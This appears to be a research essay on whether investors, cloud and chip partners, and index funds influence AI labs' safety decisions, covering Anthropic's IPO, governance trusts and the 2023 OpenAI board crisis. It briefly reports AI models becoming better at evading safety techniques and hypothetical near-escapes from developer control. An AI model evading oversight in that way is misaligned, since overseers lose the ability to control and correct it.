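Investors may also have believed the warnings and still cared more about other risks. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst note for the data company PitchBook, worked out what would justify the $965 billion valuation that private investors gave the company in June. He assumed shareholders want a return of 12 percent a year and profits eventually grow by 3 percent a year. Adding a 1 percent yearly chance of total loss would lower the value of those later profits by about a tenth. But if Anthropic kept less than 35 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, Rolfes estimated it would be worth 70 to 81 percent less, so an analyst with limited time would reasonably study those costs first.

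Another possibility is that buyers saw safety as an asset. In an interview, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes called safety central to Anthropic's brand and said that failures could damage business customers' trust. If investors were paying extra for safety, they should have paid more for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for a rival's. In June they paid less, by Rolfes's figures:

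| Lab | Valuation | Revenue at the current yearly rate | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | $20.50 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | $26–34 |
| xAI | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | $78 |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | None | – |

These ratios are a rough guide, because smaller companies can often grow faster and investors pay for growth. xAI's valuation also comes from its merger with SpaceX, and Musk controlled both companies. Still, the table shows no sign that investors pay a premium for safety.

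Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, linked the first-week slide in Anthropic's shares to governance and the supply of shares. But investors who disliked the governance may have objected to the founders' voting control rather than the public purpose.

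Finally, buyers may have been unable to price the danger at all, since no other share would be a refuge from extinction.

We can't tell from the offer price which explanation is right. A buyer might pay $83 because they dismissed the danger and thought the share was worth $83, or because they thought it would be worth $111 without the danger but accepted Amodei's highest estimate, 25 percent, and expected the loss soon. On the first morning investors paid $111.50 and then, within half an hour, about $97. When estimates of the company's value differ that much, no one can identify a discount for catastrophe.

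Later trading is more informative because investors distinguished between labs, apparently by revenue. Shares in Oracle, which has a $300 billion data center deal with OpenAI, fell 9.5 percent on December 4 after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months. Anthropic's shares rose, and an analyst quoted by Kiplinger thought demand was probably shifting between labs.

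On November 24, Axios reported that many staff at both labs thought their strongest models were too dangerous to release. The report had no such lasting effect. Anthropic's shares hit their low that week, but they had been falling since the second day of trading, and by the following Monday they had risen 44 percent from the low.

### A looser safety policy and a higher valuation

A few large investors negotiate private funding rounds directly with a lab, so they are better placed than public shareholders to ask for changes. Anthropic's 2026 rounds may show how investors use that position. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't make more capable models safe enough. It dropped that binding promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. Investors had valued Anthropic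 at $380 billion earlier that month, and by June they valued it at $965 billion.

Revenue growth is enough to explain the increase in valuation. By Rolfes's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion in February and $47 billion in late May. Revenue more than tripled while the valuation rose two and a half times, so investors paid about $20.50 for each dollar of annualized revenue, down from $27 before the policy changed.

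That February, Anthropic also refused to give the American government blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its products, Nolan reports. This refusal could explain the higher valuation as easily as the looser policy could.

The February investors had also committed their money before Anthropic announced the change. They may have known it was coming, and Anthropic may have had the next round in mind, but there is no public evidence that any investor asked for the change. A contract term or a board record would be much better evidence than the order of events.

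OpenAI's latest round doesn't clearly show that investors penalize caution. In 2026 the company paused some training, delayed a model and put off its listing, and it had to accept a lower valuation than it first sought. But its revenue had stalled by the end of November, and investors would have worried about slowing growth at any lab. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round values a company below its previous round, which hurts earlier investors and makes staff shares less attractive. A lab trying to avoid one has a strong reason to raise revenue quickly.

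### What funding depends on

The conditions investors attach to their money are better evidence of what they want than valuations. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI changed its corporate form by the end of the year. OpenAI then had a nonprofit parent and a limit on what investors could earn. The change, completed in October 2025, removed that limit.

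SoftBank's condition probably made OpenAI hurry, but OpenAI had announced its plan to restructure before SoftBank set the condition. Public officials also seem to have influenced the result. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control but reversed this after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank went ahead anyway, so investors who wanted higher returns were willing to accept a safeguard that state officials had insisted on. This is some evidence that rules can restrain a lab without driving its funders away.

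Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic in April 2026 and may invest up to $20 billion more if the company reaches commercial milestones, according to forexsrovnavac.cz, a Czech financial website. Google's further funding depends partly on revenue targets. As reported, none of these deals makes funding conditional on passing a safety test. Investors could add such a condition fairly easily, since Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company and a contract could refer to their findings.

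Two other labs raised money in circumstances that might have put investors off. In the first days of 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real women and of children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. On January 6 xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. The investors had presumably agreed to most of the terms before the scandal, so the round is weak evidence that they didn't care about it, but there is no sign that any of them withdrew. Most of the people harmed weren't xAI's customers, and in other industries shareholders have lost little over harm to non-customers unless courts made the company pay.

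Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025 although it had no revenue. They were willing to wait for profits, so pressure for quick sales isn't inevitable. But their patience doesn't show that they favored caution, since they were buying a share in what might become the most powerful technology in the world. A lab with no product also has no customers who could notice its mistakes.

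### What investors checked

Outsiders rarely see an investor's due diligence, the checks it makes before it buys, so the best public evidence is the research that analysts sell to investors. Rolfes scored the labs on five qualities:

- revenue quality (25 percent of the score)
- capital efficiency (20 percent)
- governance (20 percent)
- how durable the lab's advantage is (20 percent)
- independence in computing (15 percent)

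Anthropic scored 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8. The criteria don't include safety, and governance covers matters such as whether the founders would keep control and whether the structure might delay the listing.

When Morningstar later asked him about AI models going rogue, Rolfes called it a real investment risk, but mainly an operational one that could bring lawsuits, regulation and slower sales. He advised investors to look in the prospectus for serious safety incidents and for how Anthropic tests and monitors its models, and to check whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its best models. Investors who followed this advice would learn more about safety, but they might also value a lab less for taking precautions.

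Ordinary buyers had little chance to check anything. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The prospectus is about 240,000 words long, which takes roughly 16 hours to read, and it was published 23 days before the pricing. Professional investors had the time to read it but little leverage. Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply, and a lab that can choose among buyers can refuse any who ask for safety conditions.

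The banks that sell the shares have a legal reason to investigate, because buyers can sue them over a misleading prospectus unless the banks made reasonable checks. By June, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's offerings. But the banks' duty is to make sure that the company describes its risks accurately, so a lab could disclose a reckless plan and still sell its shares.

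### Information or legal protection?

American law gives companies good reason to write long warnings. Buyers in a public offering can sue if the prospectus is misleading about something important, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Courts often reject claims over a missed forecast if the company listed the specific risks beside it. So if Anthropic's shares collapsed after an AI disaster, its warnings would make it harder for shareholders to argue that they hadn't been told of the risk.

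The warnings could have the reverse effect if victims sued, because their lawyers could cite the filing as evidence that Anthropic foresaw the danger. Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic itself warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A company in this position does best with warnings broad enough to protect it from shareholders but too general to help anyone else.

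Investors can still learn something from the warnings. Courts have found it misleading to describe a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. Anthropic's statement that its models have become better at evading safety techniques, for example, is useful because it describes something the company has already seen. But the warnings about large risks come without probabilities, and investors have no comparable figures for other labs, so they can't tell from them whether Anthropic is more or less dangerous than OpenAI.

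Chakravorti mainly objects that the prospectus covers only what AI could cost shareholders. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on harm to everyone else, building on the periodic report that Delaware law already requires of public benefit corporations. He wants Anthropic to disclose, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Such a statement would give investors and the public better information, but few people could act on it, because in Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce a company's public benefit duties.

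### Reporting AI incidents to investors

A company publishes its prospectus once, but its risks change with each new model. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), proposes continuous reporting modeled on an SEC rule for cyberattacks. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a material cyberattack on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how they manage such risks. Strauss and colleagues would add an item for AI incidents to the 8-K and a section on AI risk to the annual report. They believe the cyber rule has made reports faster and easier to compare, and that companies now seem to spend more on cybersecurity.

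They also found that companies seldom volunteer bad news. About two-thirds of more than 7,800 8-K filings about AI were overwhelmingly positive.

The difficulty for catastrophic risk is the word "material", which describes information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Strauss and colleagues give the examples of large model failures, major outages, mistakes that require companies to compensate many customers, and losing access to another company's model. All of these soon cost the company money, whereas a test in which a model almost escaped its developer's control might cost it nothing.

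Courts decide whether an event is material by weighing how likely it is against how large it would be, so a near miss could in principle qualify. Suppose a test raised the chance of a disaster that destroys Anthropic by 1 in 1,000. At the offer price, the expected loss to shareholders would be $1.5 billion, but that is only a tenth of 1 percent of the company's value. Company lawyers could reasonably argue that investors wouldn't care. SEC guidance says that small amounts can sometimes be material for other reasons, but the company makes the first judgment. A rule meant to reveal catastrophic risk would probably have to list the events that companies must report, whether or not they think investors would care.

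An AI incident rule would also not cover labs that stay private. Before 2012, a company generally had to start publishing accounts once it had 500 registered shareholders, which pushed Google and Facebook toward going public. Congress raised the limit to 2,000, and a fund that pools many investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse the increase. Otherwise the rule would apply to Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, but OpenAI, which plans to list in 2027, could keep its incidents out of SEC filings until then and would have another reason to delay listing.

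## Can strategic partners such as Microsoft and Nvidia change what a lab does?

Because Amazon and Google run many of Anthropic's computers and resell its models, they know things about the company that buyers of its shares can't learn from a prospectus. If any outside investor could notice a lab becoming reckless and act on it, that investor would probably be a partner like these.

In principle, a partner can use several levers:

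- Votes and board seats, with which it can help choose or remove the managers.
- Consent rights, which let it block particular decisions, such as a merger or a change of legal form.
- Computing supply, since a lab that can't get chips and data centers can't train or run its models.
- Exclusive rights, such as a license to the lab's technology or a promise that the lab will use only one cloud. A partner that can carry on without the lab can make more believable threats.
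- Further money, which it can pay in installments with conditions attached.

Partners own very large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic but have little voting power in either, so their influence must come mainly from supply, licenses and money. A partner has visibly helped decide who ran a lab only once, and it had no vote at the time.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company's profit-making arm in return for a large share of future profits, but it had no seat on the board. OpenAI advised investors in its documents to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

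On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it but giving no examples. Microsoft heard the news just before the public did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day.

Over the weekend Microsoft and several venture funds pressed the board to take Altman back, and some investors considered suing it. Employees had money at stake too, because the venture fund Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. By Sunday night the talks had broken down, and the board had appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days.

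A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

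Microsoft owned the data centers OpenAI ran on, had a license to its technology and could afford to hire its entire staff. Nadella said that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". The board could have kept legal control, but OpenAI would have had hardly any staff left.

Microsoft's share price followed the news closely:

| Trading day | News | Microsoft | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
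| Friday, November 17 | The board dismisses Altman shortly before the market closes | −1.7% | +0.1% |
| Monday, November 20 | Microsoft says it is hiring Altman, and most of OpenAI's staff threaten to follow | +2.1% | +0.7% |
| Tuesday, November 21 | Talks continue | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Wednesday, November 22 | OpenAI announces Altman's return | +1.3% | +0.4% |

Microsoft lost nearly $50 billion in market value on the Friday in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, but by the following Wednesday its shares were slightly above their price before the firing. The shares rose most when Microsoft seemed likely to get OpenAI's researchers without the nonprofit board that supervised them. Shareholders may only have been relieved that Microsoft would keep the technology, but there is no sign that they valued the board's independence.

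### Did investors override a safety body?

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the episode shows what happens when people with a mission try to overrule people with money. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that raise billions from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's board put investors at risk and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Altman stayed, the directors who cared about safety lost their seats, and prominent safety researchers later left.

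The other view is that investors and staff were correcting a decision the board couldn't explain. Shear, whom the board had chosen, said he checked its reasons before taking the job and that it hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 the board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

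WilmerHale worked for directors who owed their seats to Altman's return, so its finding isn't fully independent. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and former board members testified in a 2026 trial that he had misled them. If they are right, the board's trust in Altman is hard to separate from safety, because a part-time board relies on the chief executive to tell it what the company is doing.

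Investors helped reverse, within five days, a decision that OpenAI's rules reserved for the board, and on this point the record supports the second view better. The board wasn't trying to stop a particular model or experiment, so investors didn't defeat any specific safety measure. But they would presumably have had the same power if the board had been trying to halt a dangerous project.

OpenAI's staff mattered at least as much as Microsoft. If most employees had sided with the board, Nadella's offer would have brought Microsoft only Altman, Brockman and a few colleagues. A board that published clear evidence of danger might keep its staff, which would make a partner's job offers much less of a threat.

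Fried and Reiter's other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel, and it later spun off its ice cream business.

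The comparison is weak evidence. Unilever's shares also fell in those months because investors disliked its attempt to buy another company's consumer health business. Only three companies, counting OpenAI and Anthropic, have had guardians of this kind.

### What Microsoft asked for when it had a veto

OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025 is a better test of what a partner wants, because the company couldn't change its legal form without Microsoft's agreement. SoftBank's conditional funding gave OpenAI a deadline, which strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position. Microsoft used it to get commercial terms. Its license to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing.

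Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reports that Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI was worth roughly $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5 percent. The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, can appoint every director of the corporation, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety.

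Fried doubts that this changes much. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman picked them, so they would mostly be vetoing their own decisions. Fried doesn't expect these directors to behave recklessly, but he thinks a structure like this needs to work for decades, including under successors who get on less well. He also wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the state attorneys general to loosen the agreement in order to go public at a good price.

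The 2025 deal also changed what would happen if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Originally, OpenAI's board alone could decide whether it had built AGI, and Microsoft's license would not cover AGI. The clause was supposed to keep the most powerful technology out of investors' hands, but it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had privately defined AGI as a system that could earn about $100 billion in profits.

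Under terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights would also cover models built after the declaration, but its exclusive rights would still end with AGI.

Six months later the companies rewrote the deal again. Microsoft's license became non-exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, subject to a cap and regardless of technological progress, according to OpenAI (2026). With exclusivity gone and the payments no longer dependent on technological progress, a verdict on AGI matters much less to either company's income. That should make the panel's job easier if it ever has to rule, but the announced terms don't require it to judge whether a system is safe.

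Microsoft would also find it harder to pressure OpenAI as it did in November 2023, when it offered jobs to Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff after the board fired him. It could still hire OpenAI's staff and still has a license to its technology, but OpenAI can now run on other companies' clouds.

### Anthropic's owners without votes

Anthropic gives its partners a share of the profits but no general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out its five classes of stock:

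| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and founders, among others | Together, 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners, and Anthropic's charitable fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
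| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The founders choose the other three directors through the general vote. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Their share of the vote lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the arrangement was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

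Investors used to have a little more say at Anthropic. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a board seat that the company created for its investors in 2023, alongside the seats it gave the trust. Yasmin Razavi of the venture fund Spark Capital held it. Since the listing, the general vote has filled that seat too, so the founders decide who holds it.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought stock alongside the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that all of it was Class N. These partners can't get votes from their Class N shares, but the shares become voting shares if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

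The purchases also reduced the partners' control over future funding. Before the listing, Anthropic could ask Google for up to another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google's $10 billion purchase counted toward that, so half of the conditional money is now cash that Anthropic already has. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and it paid half of that at once. Zinner notes that suppliers keep contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw the rest and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but finds no sign that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

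The founders' control also has a drawback. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, and they could give away 98 percent and still keep their say over the controlling vote. Founders who had given away nearly all their shares would lose much of the caution that comes from having most of their wealth in one company, and only their principles and reputations would replace it.

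### Can anyone overrule the trust?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be independent of both the founders and the investors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, choose their own successors, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required it to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

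People have argued since 2023 about whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has real power. The outside lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it would gain the right to elect most of the board over time. Anthropic said that year that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, which it called a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

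Fried thinks the failsafe is the best part of the design because trustees who know that investors can remove them will nudge the company but back off before investors revolt. If he is right, the trust can make Anthropic somewhat more careful but can't make it give up a great deal of money, which stopping a dangerous project might require.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went through the charter as it stood before the listing and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Anyone who wanted to turn its special stock into ordinary shares needed the trust's own consent. The power to dissolve it therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus three weeks later.

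The threat to the trust now seems to come from inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. TechCrunch's account, relayed by 凤凰网, suggests one way this could happen. One of the trust's four seats is "designated". If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's staff.

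Suppose the trust wanted four directors who would pause the training of a new model, and the founders objected. The founders' three directors would oppose the pause and three of the trust's directors would support it. The committee could give the fourth appointment to the employees, who might be reluctant to vote for a pause that would cut the value of their shares. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, she can do so because the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the stock exchange's usual rule that the committee be independent.

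Employees might just as easily side with the trust. Axios found in November that many of them were worried about the company's strongest models, and their votes could matter more than Google's $10 billion in a dispute over safety.

The trust hasn't always used the power it has. In October 2026 its directors held only three of the six occupied board seats, because it hadn't replaced a director who left in May. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei could break a tie. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. With half the seats, it could have stopped one only if Amodei or another director agreed.

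Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the trustees: the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. None of them is an AI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. This was not improper, but trustees who might later want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

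Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, but they can't control its decisions by voting. They could have a say in changing Anthropic's trust if the trust agreement still lets a supermajority of stockholders do so and counts nonvoting shares toward that supermajority. If it counts general votes instead, no supermajority can form without the founders.

### What competition authorities found

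Regulators have examined these partnerships more closely than anyone else outside the companies, though they were looking at competition. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies had received large stakes or shares of revenue, along with varying rights to consultation, exclusivity and control over some decisions. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' own cloud services.

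The staff warned that the deals could make it expensive for a lab to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others can't get. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. Access to inside information could help limit catastrophic risk, since it puts a partner in a position to monitor a lab. But cloud companies are mostly interested in information about demand and the performance of their chips.

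Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether partners had "material influence" over AI labs, meaning the power to affect a company's policy without controlling it. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had probably held such influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control, so the partnership didn't count as a merger it could review. In November 2024 it had found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. It closed its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic without deciding whether Amazon had material influence, because the companies' British business was too small to give it jurisdiction.

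Those conclusions fit the events. Microsoft helped bring back OpenAI's chief executive, but OpenAI later moved much of its computing elsewhere and made its products available on rival clouds.

### A supplier paid by volume

A partner that only owned shares would weigh a lab's profits against the chance of losing its stake. A partner that is also a supplier earns money from the chips or computing time the lab buys, so it also loses revenue when caution reduces those purchases.

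Let S be the value of the partner's stake, L the profit it would lose on sales if the lab slowed down, and d the amount by which slowing down lowers the chance of a disaster that wipes out the lab. If slowing down didn't otherwise affect the lab's value, the partner would prefer caution when

d × S > L

Google's 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic was worth about $200 billion at the offer price. If a slowdown cost Google $4 billion in profit on cloud services, Google would prefer the slowdown only if it reduced the risk of losing the whole stake in a catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. A chip company with a $10 billion stake and the same lost profit would need a reduction of more than 40 points. An investor that sold nothing to the lab would prefer the slowdown for any reduction. In practice a slowdown would also lower the value of the stake, so all three would need larger reductions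 than these.

By this reasoning, Amazon and Google have a much stronger reason for caution than companies such as Nvidia, which committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and sells chips to nearly the whole industry. If Anthropic collapsed, its customers would move to other labs, which would need more chips. Nvidia would lose heavily only if a disaster led governments to restrict every lab, so it has some reason to worry about the industry's overall safety record but little reason to worry about any one lab's.

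Fixed contracts give a supplier less reason to oppose a pause, because they shift the cost to the lab. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing even if it doesn't use it, so a supplier would keep collecting during a pause and lose nothing until the contract ended. Zinner puts Anthropic's payments due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, at $70.7 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year. A lab in that position needs its revenue to keep growing, even if none of its partners asks it to hurry.

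Anthropic had $131 billion before the listing and expects to keep $117 billion from it, which together would cover payments at that rate for more than three years. So it could afford a pause of a few months. A pause of several years would be much harder, because the commitments total roughly $900 billion.

Some deals have tied a partner's investment to how much computing the lab installs or buys. AMD's money depends on how many of its chips Anthropic installs. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt of OpenAI's data centers came into use, though the companies didn't carry it out in that form. Microsoft's promise in late 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which Nolan mentions, came with Anthropic's promise to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Each deal rewards the lab for building more, and none of them,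 as announced, includes a similar reward for more testing.

### What partners say, and whether they attach safety conditions

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued against slowing AI down. In 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei had said about the subject, and that AI should be developed in the open to make it safe. Early in 2026 he complained that constant talk of doom was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

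Huang could be right even though Nvidia profits when labs spend more. Safety research also needs chips, and some risks fall as models become more reliable. His argument is weaker for risks that grow with capability, such as a model that can evade its developer's control, because the same spending increases the risk and funds work to reduce it. If his view were only about where money does the most good, Nvidia would probably favor buyers who devote more of their computing to safety work, but it hasn't announced any such preference.

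Microsoft has taken nearly the opposite position in a draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

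The code covers models that Microsoft builds, but not the OpenAI and Anthropic models it also sells. Microsoft could require any model it sells to meet the same standard, though it has announced no such requirement. This would be an unusually practical form of pressure because it wouldn't need a vote or a board seat.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve powerful models before release, which was the closest thing to a safety condition between a lab and its partner. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. In that case, it was the partner that went ahead without a check meant to restrain both companies.

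Beyond that, no partner is publicly known to have made its funding or computing capacity conditional on a lab's safety. Private terms could exist. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's. But companies may black out only information they consider immaterial to investors. A clause that let Google stop paying after a failed safety test would be hard to call immaterial, so one is unlikely to be among the redactions.

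A single partner would have trouble getting a clause requiring safety tests. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and if one of them insisted on the tests, the other two could offer the same capacity without them. All three could insist together, but they compete with one another and with Anthropic, so competition authorities would want to examine any agreement among them to limit what they sell to a rival lab.

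## Do pension funds, index funds and sovereign funds press labs on safety?

Pension funds and index funds sell nothing to the labs, so unlike Nvidia or Amazon, they lose no orders when a lab slows down. They also own shares in nearly every large listed company, so if one lab caused a disaster, they would lose money on many other holdings too. Some legal scholars therefore expect such investors to restrain companies that harm the rest of the economy. On AI, these funds have mostly asked about issues such as misinformation, data use and electricity rather than catastrophic risk.

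### Owning the companies a lab might hurt

An index fund holds shares in every company in a market index, usually in proportion to each company's size. Large pension funds spread their money widely and end up with similar holdings.

In the earlier example, a careful lab is worth 170 and a fast one 200, but with probability p the fast lab causes harm of 5,000 and becomes worthless. Someone who owns only the lab prefers care when p is above 15 percent. Now suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 falls on other companies in the same owner's portfolio. That owner prefers care when

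170 > (1 − p) × 200 − p × 2,000, which means p > 30/2,200 ≈ 1.4%

The size of the stake doesn't matter if the fund owns the same fraction of the lab as of everything else. With 5 percent of each, it gains 1.5 from speed and loses 110 in a disaster, so the threshold is the same. The fund also loses little if a careful lab's customers move to a listed rival, because it owns the rival too.

*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) applies this reasoning to climate change. In its example, BlackRock, the largest asset manager, forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent, and their shares fall by 20 percent. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on those shares but, according to a standard climate model, avoid $9.7 billion in damage to its other holdings, so it should force the cuts. Condon calls this an oversimplification, and the margin is thin for an estimate that depends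 on forecasts covering a century.

Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from portfolio theory. Investors can protect themselves against one company's troubles by owning many companies, but not against a risk that hits all of them, so Gordon argues that index funds should focus on the shared risks. For example, if an activist investor pushes a very large bank to take more risk and its managers resist, an index fund should side with the managers, even if the activist's plan would raise the bank's own expected returns. The same argument applies to a lab that could cause a catastrophe.

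### What a fund counts, and what it is paid to do

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, thinks the argument is greatly overstated. Funds count only harm to the companies they own, so in the example they ignore 3,000 of the 5,000 in harm, which falls on people and small firms outside any portfolio. Funds also have less exposure to harm in some regions. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's people but supply 8 percent of the revenue of companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds.

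A fund that owns the whole market would also share in the gains from speed. Chipmakers, cloud companies and ordinary businesses that use AI might all be worth more if the lab moved fast and nothing went wrong. The 1.4 percent figure is sensitive to this, and to which other companies a fund holds:

| What the owner holds | Prefers care above |
|---|---|
| The lab alone | 15% |
| The lab, plus companies that would lose 200 in the disaster | 7.5% |
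| The lab, plus companies that would lose 2,000 | 1.4% |
| The same, if speed also adds 100 to the other companies' value when there is no disaster | 5.7% |
| For comparison, society, counting all the harm | 0.58% |

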